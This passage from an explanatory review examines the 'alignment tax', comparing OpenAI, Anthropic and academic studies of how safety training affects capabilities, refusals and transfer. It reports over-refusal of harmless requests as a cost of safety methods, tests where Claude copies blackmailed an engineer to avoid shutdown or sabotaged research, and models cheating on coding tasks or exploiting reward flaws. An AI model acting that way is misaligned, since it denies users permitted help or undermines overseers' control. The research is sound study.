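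Pathmanathan and Huang used this to make the students safer. They generated eight answers and kept the one for which the trained student's internal state least resembled the original's. On average, this cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three sets of jailbreaks, including StrongREJECT. It also lowered scores by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% on MMLU, which they described as a minimal loss. Generating eight answers to use one also adds 700% to the computing required, which is a further alignment tax by Jan Leike's measure.

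Their results also include what looks like an alignment bonus. The method reads the internal state at one layer of the network, and the figures above, which show a tax, come from using layer 12 every time. When Pathmanathan and Huang picked the best layer for each model and benchmark after seeing the scores, attacks fell by 42% to 56%, while scores rose by 7.8% in mathematics and 17.6% on MMLU. They presented these numbers as an upper bound, because a developer would not know in advance which layer to choose.

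## Experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic that change only the safety training

OpenAI could not show how much of o1's lead over GPT-4o came from deliberative alignment, because the two models differed in many other ways. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic ran four studies that come closer to changing only the safety training. In all four, the newer training improved the models' behaviour, and in three the improvement carried over to situations outside the training data. There is less evidence about the models' skills. Test scores rose in one of OpenAI's studies, while one of Anthropic's shows signs of a tax on following instructions.

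### Why a matched comparison is stronger

For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced refusal training with safe-completion, which rewards helpfulness within the safety rules. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) tested the new method by comparing GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model that had refusal training. They also trained two smaller models, similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion. These two models had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training.

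On malicious prompts, GPT-5 Thinking's answers were safe about 10 percentage points more often than o3's, but the two smaller models were about equally safe. GPT-5's other improvements may explain the 10-point gap, or safe-completion may work better in a stronger model, as OpenAI suggested. Comparing the released models can't settle this because they differ in more than their safety training. On dual-use prompts, which look legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose, the models trained with safe-completion were safer in both comparisons, so at least part of that improvement comes from the method.

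The matched comparison of the two smaller models shows which of two kinds of safety training works better at one size, but not how either kind affects capabilities compared with no safety training.

### How the safe-completion reward works

Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether to answer or decline a request. This can make the wording of a request matter more than its content. In one of OpenAI's examples, o3 gave a user the technical details of igniting a firework charge from a distance, but flatly refused when the user asked for the same details in more suspicious wording.

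Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. It begins like deliberative alignment, with fine-tuning on reasoning that refers to the safety rules, but the model learns to choose between three kinds of response. It can answer in full, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline while explaining why and suggesting alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

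reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for an answer that follows the rules, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a minor one. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's wider interests, for example with a clear explanation and a safer alternative.

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal modern cars. OpenAI's rules allow a broad overview of well-known methods but not working instructions. The scores below are invented.

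| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| General overview with the same advice | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Overview with some technical details | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The general overview gets a higher reward because adding technical details raises helpfulness by about 29% but lowers safety by 30%. More detail increases the reward only when the proportional gain in helpfulness outweighs the loss in safety.

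OpenAI multiplies the two scores instead of adding them, so the full instructions and the flat refusal each earn zero rather than 1.0. The reward alone therefore does not favor a flat refusal over a dangerous answer. The method relies on the model producing a response that scores higher than both, which is nearly always possible because even a refusal with a useful explanation earns some reward.

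### More helpful answers at about the same level of safety

OpenAI tested the matched models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and collected four answers to each prompt from each model. About two thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour. A reasoning model marked each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

The model trained with safe-completion was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. The helpfulness of its safe answers rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious prompts.

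The scoring scale explains why the last figure shows a model being more helpful to criminals. A flat refusal scores 1 and an answer that offers only safety information scores 2, so a model can gain a point by explaining the risks instead of just refusing. This is a better answer, but it gives the user no more of what they asked for.

Scoring helpfulness only on safe answers can also mislead. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are flat refusals scoring 1 and 50 are full answers scoring 4. If 20 of the full answers are unsafe, the average over the rest is:

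(50 × 1 + 30 × 4) ÷ 80 ≈ 2.1

Now suppose that ten of the flat refusals become unsafe answers. They drop out of the calculation, and the average becomes:

(40 × 1 + 30 × 4) ÷ 70 ≈ 2.3

The model's helpfulness score has gone up even though the model has become more dangerous and none of its safe answers have improved. This effect is unlikely to explain much of OpenAI's result, because overall safety held steady, but it shows why the helpfulness score means little without the safety score.

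People who had not seen OpenAI's rules reached similar conclusions. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. Reviewers found it more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. On 620 other prompts related to biological risks, the automatic grader found the two models equally safe and the safe-completion model about half a point more helpful.

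Some of the gain in helpfulness may come from looser rules. While developing the method, OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour from banning advice and instructions to banning answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. If the refusal-trained model learned the stricter rules, the comparison measures the combined effect of the new rules and the new reward.

This is good evidence for a claim about refusals, because OpenAI made a model's responses to risky prompts more useful without making them less safe. The study didn't test mathematics, programming or general knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the training helped or hurt the model's capabilities.

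### Good conduct beyond the training data

OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits tested a claim about transfer. Jagadeesh and colleagues used a language model to write conversations that called for one of 15 traits in one of 12 fields, each with its own marking scheme. In one conversation, an engineer wants to brighten the lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visitor arrives in 50 minutes, which would require updating their software while most of them are working. A good answer looks for a way to avoid the update, or limits it to a few robots that are charging.

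The team replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with these conversations. The baseline model used the same amount of computing but only the ordinary data. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 separately designed tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and its average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

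Another version of the experiment used only health conversations for the 5%. The resulting model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average, with one significant decline. On a test with coding tasks that the model can't complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The model learned nothing about programming from the health conversations, so this looks like genuine transfer.

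The gain came from the reward rather than the conversations. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests with the original reward, but on none of them when the team kept the mixed-field conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead.

The improvement was smaller on realistic material. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real users, and on these the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 must therefore have been about three times as large:

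(53 × 9.1 − 16 × 3.6) ÷ 37 ≈ 11.5 points

Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, but the team could not rule out that the model behaved better when it recognized a test.

One comparison in the study was not matched. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice, then used a set of general alignment questions to measure how far the damage spread. The trait-trained model's score fell by 7 points, while the comparison model's fell by 46. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the protection might come from any long run of reinforcement learning, as they acknowledged.

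### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Anthropic's researchers found that the training data most like a test was not the most effective at stopping Claude from misbehaving in it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then put each copy in fictional situations designed to tempt it and measured how often it blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

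| Training examples | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Claude behaving well in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advising users on ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the first set of examples, in which Claude always resisted the temptation, helped only a little. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice set did as well as the largest set with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the user, not Claude, faced the dilemma. It also produced the best-behaved model on a wider assessment of alignment. The quality of the advice was essential. When the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour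 rate rose back to 19%.

In a second experiment, the team trained a base model on documents about the principles and stories about AIs that behave admirably, then on ordinary chat data. The model's rate of blackmail was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents and stories. The team's explanation is that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents remained after later reinforcement learning.

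In the second experiment, the model trained on the documents also received more training than its comparison model. Training the comparison model on an equal amount of unrelated text would have been a better control. However, some kinds of documents worked better than others, which suggests that the content mattered.

Both results support a transfer claim. *Teaching Claude Why* reports no tests of general skill, so the results don't show whether Claude became better or worse at anything else. Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so it presumably found any loss acceptable, but this doesn't show how large the loss was, if there was one.

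Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested transfer across many more methods. In this study for Anthropic, agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model proposed training methods and tried them on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. They worked on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each safety test, the researchers calculated:

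share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

The team ranked the methods by how much of the gap to a perfect score they closed. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half of it. Each problem had three to five tests, which the team combined with a geometric mean that is zero if any one test fails to improve. The best method for each problem closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward). For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the score on a safety test that the agents had never seen.

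The agents' improvements carried over to other tests only when the agents had several tests to guide them. When they worked on prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is reading) with only one test, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On a second test of the same problem, it closed 2.0% of the gap, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

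### Refusals as the price of better conduct

A model can raise its score on many safety tests by refusing more often. In OpenAI's trait experiment, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat, where the increase was about one extra refusal per 83 conversations. If most of those extra refusals were of harmless requests, which seems likely, the training had a small alignment tax.

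Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether refusals explained their results by looking only at questions that neither model had refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11 points, but most of that gain came from seven tests of the same traits the team had trained. On the other 13, the average gain was about 6 points, so the improvement still transferred beyond the trained traits, though by less than the headline figure. The gain disappeared on a test of scheming and on one of deception in the chain of thought, so the improvement on those two tests when refusals are included probably came largely from refusing more.

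Anthropic's automated researchers ran into the same problem on larger models. In two runs of a week each, 12 agents at a time tried to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. One run used an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the other used one with 72 billion. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly more likely to refuse harmless requests. This rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections for the smaller model and contributed to 84 of the 90 for the larger one.

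The best accepted method for the smaller model had a combined safety score of 21.6, while the best rejected method scored 48.0. For requests that could help someone cause serious harm, the accepted method closed 9% of the gap and the rejected one closed 43%. The agents found much larger safety gains only in models that also refused more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues noted that a method that avoids this trade-off might exist, since the search stopped after a week.

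This is strong evidence against the claim that these methods generally make models refuse more. Safe-completion improved helpfulness at about the same level of safety, but it started from a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse, which left many flat refusals to improve on.

### Tests of skill

The trait experiment is the only one of the four that offers direct support for an alignment bonus. OpenAI gave both models four tests at the end of training:

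| Test | Baseline | With trait training | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 | 2.2 to 7.1 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 | −1.1 to 10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 | 4.8 to 9.4 |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 | −3.5 to 5.9 |

The gains in science and software engineering are statistically significant, and the trait-trained model achieved them despite having 5% less ordinary training data than the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues concluded only that the training had not damaged the model's abilities.

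Their caution seems right, even though the figures look like a bonus. The intervals presumably cover variation between test questions and attempts, but two training runs on the same data can also end with different scores. OpenAI would need to repeat both runs to find out how much of the 7-point gain in software engineering is due to chance.

Some of the traits are also close to skills. One rewards packing as much practical value as possible into a short answer, and another rewards moving an unclear task forward in small, reversible steps. A model that learned these habits might well become a better programmer, but many people would call that ordinary training in usefulness. However, a model that learned not to cheat on coding tasks might solve more of them properly, which would be a real benefit of alignment.

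OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations using models it has already trained. In the paper, it reports only alignment and health test scores for the control model, which was trained on the same conversations but with a general helpfulness reward. If that model also improved on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro, the conversations would explain the gains; otherwise, the case for an alignment bonus would be much stronger.

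In Anthropic's automated-researcher study, Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, whose instructions software can check. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

This rule is lenient because the sample has only 200 questions. A model that gets 70% of them right has an interval of about 6 points on either side. The trained model's interval is about as wide, so the two stop overlapping only if the score falls by about 13 points. Chen and colleagues gave a similar threshold, roughly 11 to 13 points, and said the check rules out a collapse but does not show that skills are unchanged.

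For the best methods, MMLU scores stayed level or rose in eight of the ten cases and GSM8K scores in seven, though one method cost 10 points on GSM8K. IFEval scores fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12.0 points in five of them. None of these falls was large enough to fail the check. Taken together, however, they are hard to put down to chance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, and the ten results were independent, the probability of ten falls would be:

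0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The ten cases used only five original models, so they are not fully independent. Even if they count as only five results, the probability of this outcome by chance is about 3%. The most likely explanation is a real alignment tax on following instructions.

Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that Claude had found fixes for all ten problems "without degrading capabilities", but the IFEval results do not support that. Anthropic added that the accepted methods might have harmed abilities that nobody measured. The tests that the agents never saw all measured safety, so every skill score comes from a test that also helped decide which methods to keep. New skill tests would give a fairer estimate and might show a larger alignment tax.

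### What a control without safety training would add

None of the four studies includes a model that has had no alignment training and is otherwise identical to the one under test.

| Study | Comparison model | Tests of skill | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion | Trained to refuse | None | Refusal |
| Beneficial traits | Ordinary reinforcement learning data only | Four, with two significant gains | Transfer, with some evidence of a capability bonus |
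| *Teaching Claude Why* | Claude Sonnet 4, or a model that skipped the documents | None | Transfer |
| Automated researchers | Open models already trained to follow instructions | Three, with lower scores on one in every case | Transfer, with a probable capability tax |

OpenAI's comparison of two matched models, one trained with refusals and one with safe-completion, can't show whether either method has an alignment tax, because both models had safety training. Suppose the refusal-trained model scored 64 on a mathematics test and the safe-completion model scored 66. If a third model with no safety training scored 70, refusal training would have a tax of 6 points and safe-completion a tax of 4. If the third model scored 60, both methods would have a bonus.

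A third model would also show how many of the needless refusals the safety training caused.

A developer could build this control in two reasonable ways. It could leave out the safety data and train for less time, which would show how the safety training affects a finished model's skills. Or it could replace the safety data with ordinary training data, which would also account for the skills the model might have learned from ordinary data in that time. The second is a harder test of a claimed bonus. OpenAI's trait experiment used a version of it, since its baseline used ordinary data for the extra 5%, but that data may have included some alignment training.

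Anthropic could run a version of this test on a much larger model. In the automated-researcher study, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the released model. The versions before and after this training differ only in those examples, so giving both the same skill tests would show whether the training weakened or improved the model's skills.

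## Tests of the tax by outside researchers on open models

Anyone can download an open model, train it on safety data and run the same tests before and after, so researchers outside the leading labs can measure the alignment tax directly. Most of those who have tried found a tax. Average scores on reasoning tests changed by anything from a loss of about 31 points to a gain of just over 1, and much of that range seems to come from the choice of training data and settings. Most of these researchers work at universities, but a few work for companies that train models themselves.

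### Averaging the old and new weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and used the result as their baseline before alignment. They then aligned it with Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best one, and they trained the model on the selected answers.

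As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. If the team had stopped early and tested only common sense, it would have found an alignment bonus.

The best simple remedy was to average each of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before and after RLHF:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

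Averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment training requires no further training. If a weight was 0.20 before and 0.30 after, and α, the share given to the later weight, is 0.4, the averaged weight is 0.24. For a given level of reward, averaging preserved more skill than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early and penalizing the model for moving away from its old weights. It also beat replaying pretraining text, the idea behind InstructGPT's pretraining mix, on two of three benchmarks. Replay may have done less well because the replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

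These remedies generally recovered skills but lowered the reward, so they reduced the tax partly by reducing the alignment. However, averaging only the lower layers of the network raised both the reward and the test scores. Lin and colleagues suggested that those layers hold basic features, such as representations of words, that are useful for both. They then chose a separate α for each block of layers, which improved the trade-off further, and got similar results with the larger Mistral-7B.

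### The "safety tax" in reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found much larger losses in models that reason at length before answering. Its main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason. That training had raised the model's test scores but made it far more willing to answer harmful questions.

The team trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples from one of two safety datasets, DirectRefusal or SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, which the team built, every harmful question is paired with the same short reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning specific to each question. The team tested skills on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

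| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The tax was 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal more than wiped out the benefit of the reasoning training.

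DirectRefusal may have done so much damage because it taught the model to stop reasoning. The team didn't train a comparison copy on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short, fixed reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the safety content. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that shorter safety reasoning could give a better balance between safety and skill, so short reasoning may not be the whole problem.

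Huang and colleagues concluded that there seemed to be an unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning, but one of their own results does not fit that conclusion. When they trained another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell by 8 points and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model got worse at science without getting safer, which looks more like the effect of unsuitable training than a trade-off.

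### A smaller loss with better examples

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, also used 1,000 examples but lost far less. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each one with the relevant safety rules in its prompt, much as in deliberative alignment. GPT-4o scored the results, and from the examples with full marks the team chose 1,000 that covered a wide range of risks. They then used these to train five reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning smaller models on R1's output.

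| Parameters | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8 billion | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14 billion | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32 billion | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Safety improved by 40 percentage points on average, and reasoning fell by 1.1.

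The largest model's bonus of 1.3 points depends on one test. The reasoning score is an unweighted average of five tests, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose by 7.4 points. The average of the other four fell by about a quarter of a point. AIME, which has only 30 problems, counts as much in the score as MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,102 difficult exam questions.

MMLU-Pro is therefore the most precise of the five tests. On it, the smallest model lost 1.3 points, the three middle-sized models gained 0.3 to 0.5, and the largest gained 1.2. The standard error for the largest model's gain is about 0.6 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. This is weak evidence of a small bonus in larger models, in line with the effect of size that Anthropic reported in 2022.

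Both teams trained the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tested it on GPQA. Its score fell by 15 points after training on DirectRefusal and by 1 after SafeChain, and rose by 5 after STAR-1. The teams' training differed in learning rate as well as dataset, with Huang and colleagues using a rate five times as high. The 5-point gain is ten questions out of 198, or about one standard error, so it could be chance, but the 15-point loss is too large for that.

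Wang and colleagues also saw signs of a different tax, over-refusal, when they tested the STAR-1-trained models on XSTest. They tried to fix it by adding harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. Averaged over two models, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Reasoning rose slightly, from 56.3% to 57.2%.

### Lower scores behind a claim of retained ability

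In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short summary of the answer they would give, check it against safety rules, and then either answer or refuse. The user sees only the final answer or refusal. They reasoned that a jailbreak can disguise the purpose of a request, but the harm is easier to spot in the answer. The team included researchers at ByteDance, which develops its own models.

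The method, called ReSA, worked well against jailbreaks. According to one automatic grader, the share of safe responses from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 50% to 90% after fine-tuning on 80,000 examples, and to 99% in a version trained with reinforcement learning.

Cao and colleagues' test scores show an alignment tax, although they wrote that their models maintained general reasoning ability. All four trained models scored lower than their originals on mathematics, programming and MMLU. Llama's average on the three tests was 61.9% before training, 59.8% after fine-tuning and 57.6% with reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 78.0%, 75.5% and 76.1%. The MMLU losses of 2.2 to 2.9 points are hard to attribute to chance, since that test has about 14,000 questions. The researchers' claim is fairer as a comparison with other methods, since the same two models lost 7.4 and 5.9 points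 when trained on WildJailbreak, a larger public safety dataset.

The results on needless refusals also depend on the test. With reinforcement learning, Qwen answered 99.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 94.4%. On harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, it answered 88.8%, down from 99.2%.

The extra drafting and checking also made the fine-tuned Qwen model take 33% longer than the original to complete MATH500. A version that skips the check on ordinary questions reduced the extra time to about 7%.

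### One recipe with opposite effects on two models

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B the same alignment training. They first fine-tuned each base model on ordinary conversations, then added one new layer and trained only that layer, using direct preference optimization on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

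The resulting model can run with or without the new layer, and a setting called λ controls how the two outputs combine. A language model gives every possible next token a score, which it converts into a probability. The combined score is:

combined score = λ × score with alignment + (1 − λ) × score without alignment

Suppose a token scores 1.0 without alignment and 1.6 with it. The combined score is 1.0 at λ = 0, 1.3 at λ = 0.5 and 1.6 at λ = 1. At λ = 2 it is 2.2, which exaggerates the training's effect. The proper before-and-after comparison is therefore between λ = 0 and λ = 1. In theory, setting λ to 2 has roughly the same effect as halving the KL penalty during training.

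| λ | Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Llama, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 72.7 | 60.7 | 58.4 | 56.9 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 54.7 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tax at λ = 1 is:

Qwen: 82.2 − 72.7 = 9.5 points

Llama: 57.0 − 60.7 = −3.7 points

On GSM8K at λ = 1, Qwen had a large tax and Llama had a bonus. Zhu and colleagues summarized the results as a slight decrease in reasoning ability, which doesn't match either model's score at that setting. Llama lost ability only at λ = 2, where its tax was 2.3 points and Qwen's was 16.7. Both models gained steadily on TruthfulQA, as expected, since honesty was a training goal.

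The researchers did not explain why the two models' results differed. Qwen started 25 points higher, so it had more skill to lose. The tests included no worked examples, so Llama's gain might be another case of training that makes existing skill easier to use.

Some of the damage may also come from the added layer. On conversations with two questions, Qwen's score for its second answer fell from 7.01 to 6.70 out of 10 with the added layer. In one case the model solved a puzzle about coloured cars in a car park, but when asked to list the colours in order, it listed popular car colours. Zhu and colleagues blamed the preference data, which contains only single questions. But when they trained the whole model on the same data, the second-answer score rose to 7.80. Qwen's loss in mathematics may also be smaller under ordinary training, but they did not report GSM8K scores for that version.

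### Removing part of each safety update

Sun and colleagues tried to prevent the tax during training. At each step, training computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A change that makes the model safer may also damage an old skill. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, estimates which directions of change affect selected skills and removes them from the safety update:

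projected gradient = g − Σ (g · uⱼ) uⱼ

Here g is the safety gradient, and each uⱼ is a direction of length 1 that affects a selected skill. The team calculated these directions from about 200 helpful answers and 200 truthful ones, and updated them regularly because they shift as the model changes.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and a skill depends only on the first weight, so u is (1, 0). The dot product g · u is 3, and the projected gradient is (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Training then changes only the second weight, so the skill is unaffected. In a real model this holds only approximately, and only for small steps.

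The projection removes these directions whether the safety update would have harmed the skill or helped it, so it can block a bonus as well as a tax.

The team compared its method with weight averaging and mixing in 10,000 general examples. The table below shows results for supervised safety training followed by direct preference optimization. The tax is the fall in the unweighted average of the six tests that Sun and colleagues counted as general ability. A higher StrongREJECT score means the model resisted more harmful requests.

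| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: tax in points | Qwen2.5-7B: StrongREJECT | Llama 3.1 8B: tax in points | Llama 3.1 8B: StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | – | 44.8 | – | 56.6 |
| Safety training alone | 5.1 | 95.5 | 6.3 | 99.9 |
| With weight averaging | 2.4 | 73.4 | 1.1 | 83.3 |
| With general data | 2.9 | 73.2 | 1.3 | 75.7 |
| With gradient projection | 1.9 | 97.1 | 1.4 | 94.5 |

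All three remedies removed much of the tax, but averaging and general data also lost much of the safety, while gradient projection kept most of it. Gradient projection did less well with Llama on another safety test, WildChat, where the model scored 45.8, compared with 59.4 after safety training alone.

The averages combine uneven results. Qwen's score for following instructions was 64.3 originally, 51.9 after ordinary safety training and 64.0 with projection. Its MMLU score fell from 73.5 to 72.1 after ordinary safety training and to 70.6 with projection, so projection made that loss worse. The method protects only skills that its reference examples represent.

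The paper's main summary figure, the "average gain", makes the benefit of projection hard to judge. It averages the relative changes on ten tests, four of them safety tests. For Qwen, it rises from 34.0% with ordinary training to 42.7% with projection. SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, accounts for 7.5 points of this 8.8-point increase, because Qwen's score there rose from 0.53% to 3.03%, a large relative change on a test where the model almost always fails. The plain averages in the table are better evidence that the method works.

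Projection also lengthened one supervised training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data took over four hours.

### Less varied and shorter answers

Alignment can also make a model's answers less varied. A user can estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question ten times. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital six times and Canberra four times, the user knows to look it up. If alignment training makes it answer Sydney all ten times, the user loses that warning, even though the training removed none of the model's knowledge.

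In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens on TruthfulQA questions. All ten answers were essentially the same for 1.0% of questions in the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% in the finished model. On such questions, comparing the answers cannot show whether they are right. Accuracy scores would not reveal this tax or a similar one, GPT-4's loss of calibration.

The cause is less certain, because the two Qwen models differ in all their training after pretraining. Liu therefore tested another model at each stage of training and found rates of 0.0% in the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after direct preference optimization. The last increase is only five of the 200 questions. The model's uncertainty about each next token, measured separately, also fell most in the last stage, which supports preference training as the cause. But Tulu 3, an open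 model whose developers used a different recipe, reached only 0.5%, so the loss is avoidable.

Answer length also affects the estimate. In a 50-question check, Qwen's rate fell from 32% to 8% when the limit on answer length was raised, but a 200-question check still found 33.5% at the higher limit. Liu, who worked alone, used models compressed to run on a personal computer, so the study is worth repeating at full precision.

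Training a model's writing style can also have side effects. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained Qwen3.8-27B for the company ThakiCloud to write short, plain Korean answers. The median answer shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The model also gave fewer of the expected warnings about financial risk, such as that an investor could lose money. The rate fell from 27.6% to 6.1% by the stricter of two automatic counts.

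Most of that loss arose because the retrained model's answers were shorter. When Han told the original and retrained models to write answers of the same length, the gap shrank to 3–5 points for answers of 400 characters or more, and there was no clear gap at 200 or fewer. The retrained model could still give the warnings but usually stopped before reaching them. One weakness is that Han could not confirm afterwards which model had produced each set of financial answers.

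The study also included a control that most work on the alignment tax lacks. Han trained other copies on the same prompts in the same way, but with the original long answers. On social questions with too little information to answer, the models should have said the answer was unknown. The three copies trained for style instead chose an answer 0.8 points more often than the original model on average, while the three control copies did so 1.5 points less often. The effect is small and concerns conduct rather than skill, but the control shows that the form of the training answers caused the difference.

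### How far the results apply to frontier labs

The models in these studies have between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. If the tax shrinks as models grow, the results overstate what a frontier lab would lose. The MMLU-Pro scores after STAR-1 training fit that pattern, but Sun and colleagues found no steady decline in the tax across three sizes of Qwen2.5. After supervised safety training, instruction-following scores fell by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion.

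The researchers also used simpler training methods than large developers do. In several studies, they trained a finished model only on safety examples, sometimes just 1,000 of them. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained R1 on reasoning, helpfulness and safety together in its final stage, which makes a model less likely to lose its reasoning ability.

Poor training settings alone can cause a large drop in a model's scores. When Zhu and colleagues trained all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights on preference data, the model scored 8.45 out of 10 for conversation at one learning rate and 4.56 at a rate ten times as high. A team that tried only the higher rate could have reported a severe alignment tax. Frontier labs have the resources to search for better settings, although OpenAI tried only two learning rates for its largest InstructGPT model.

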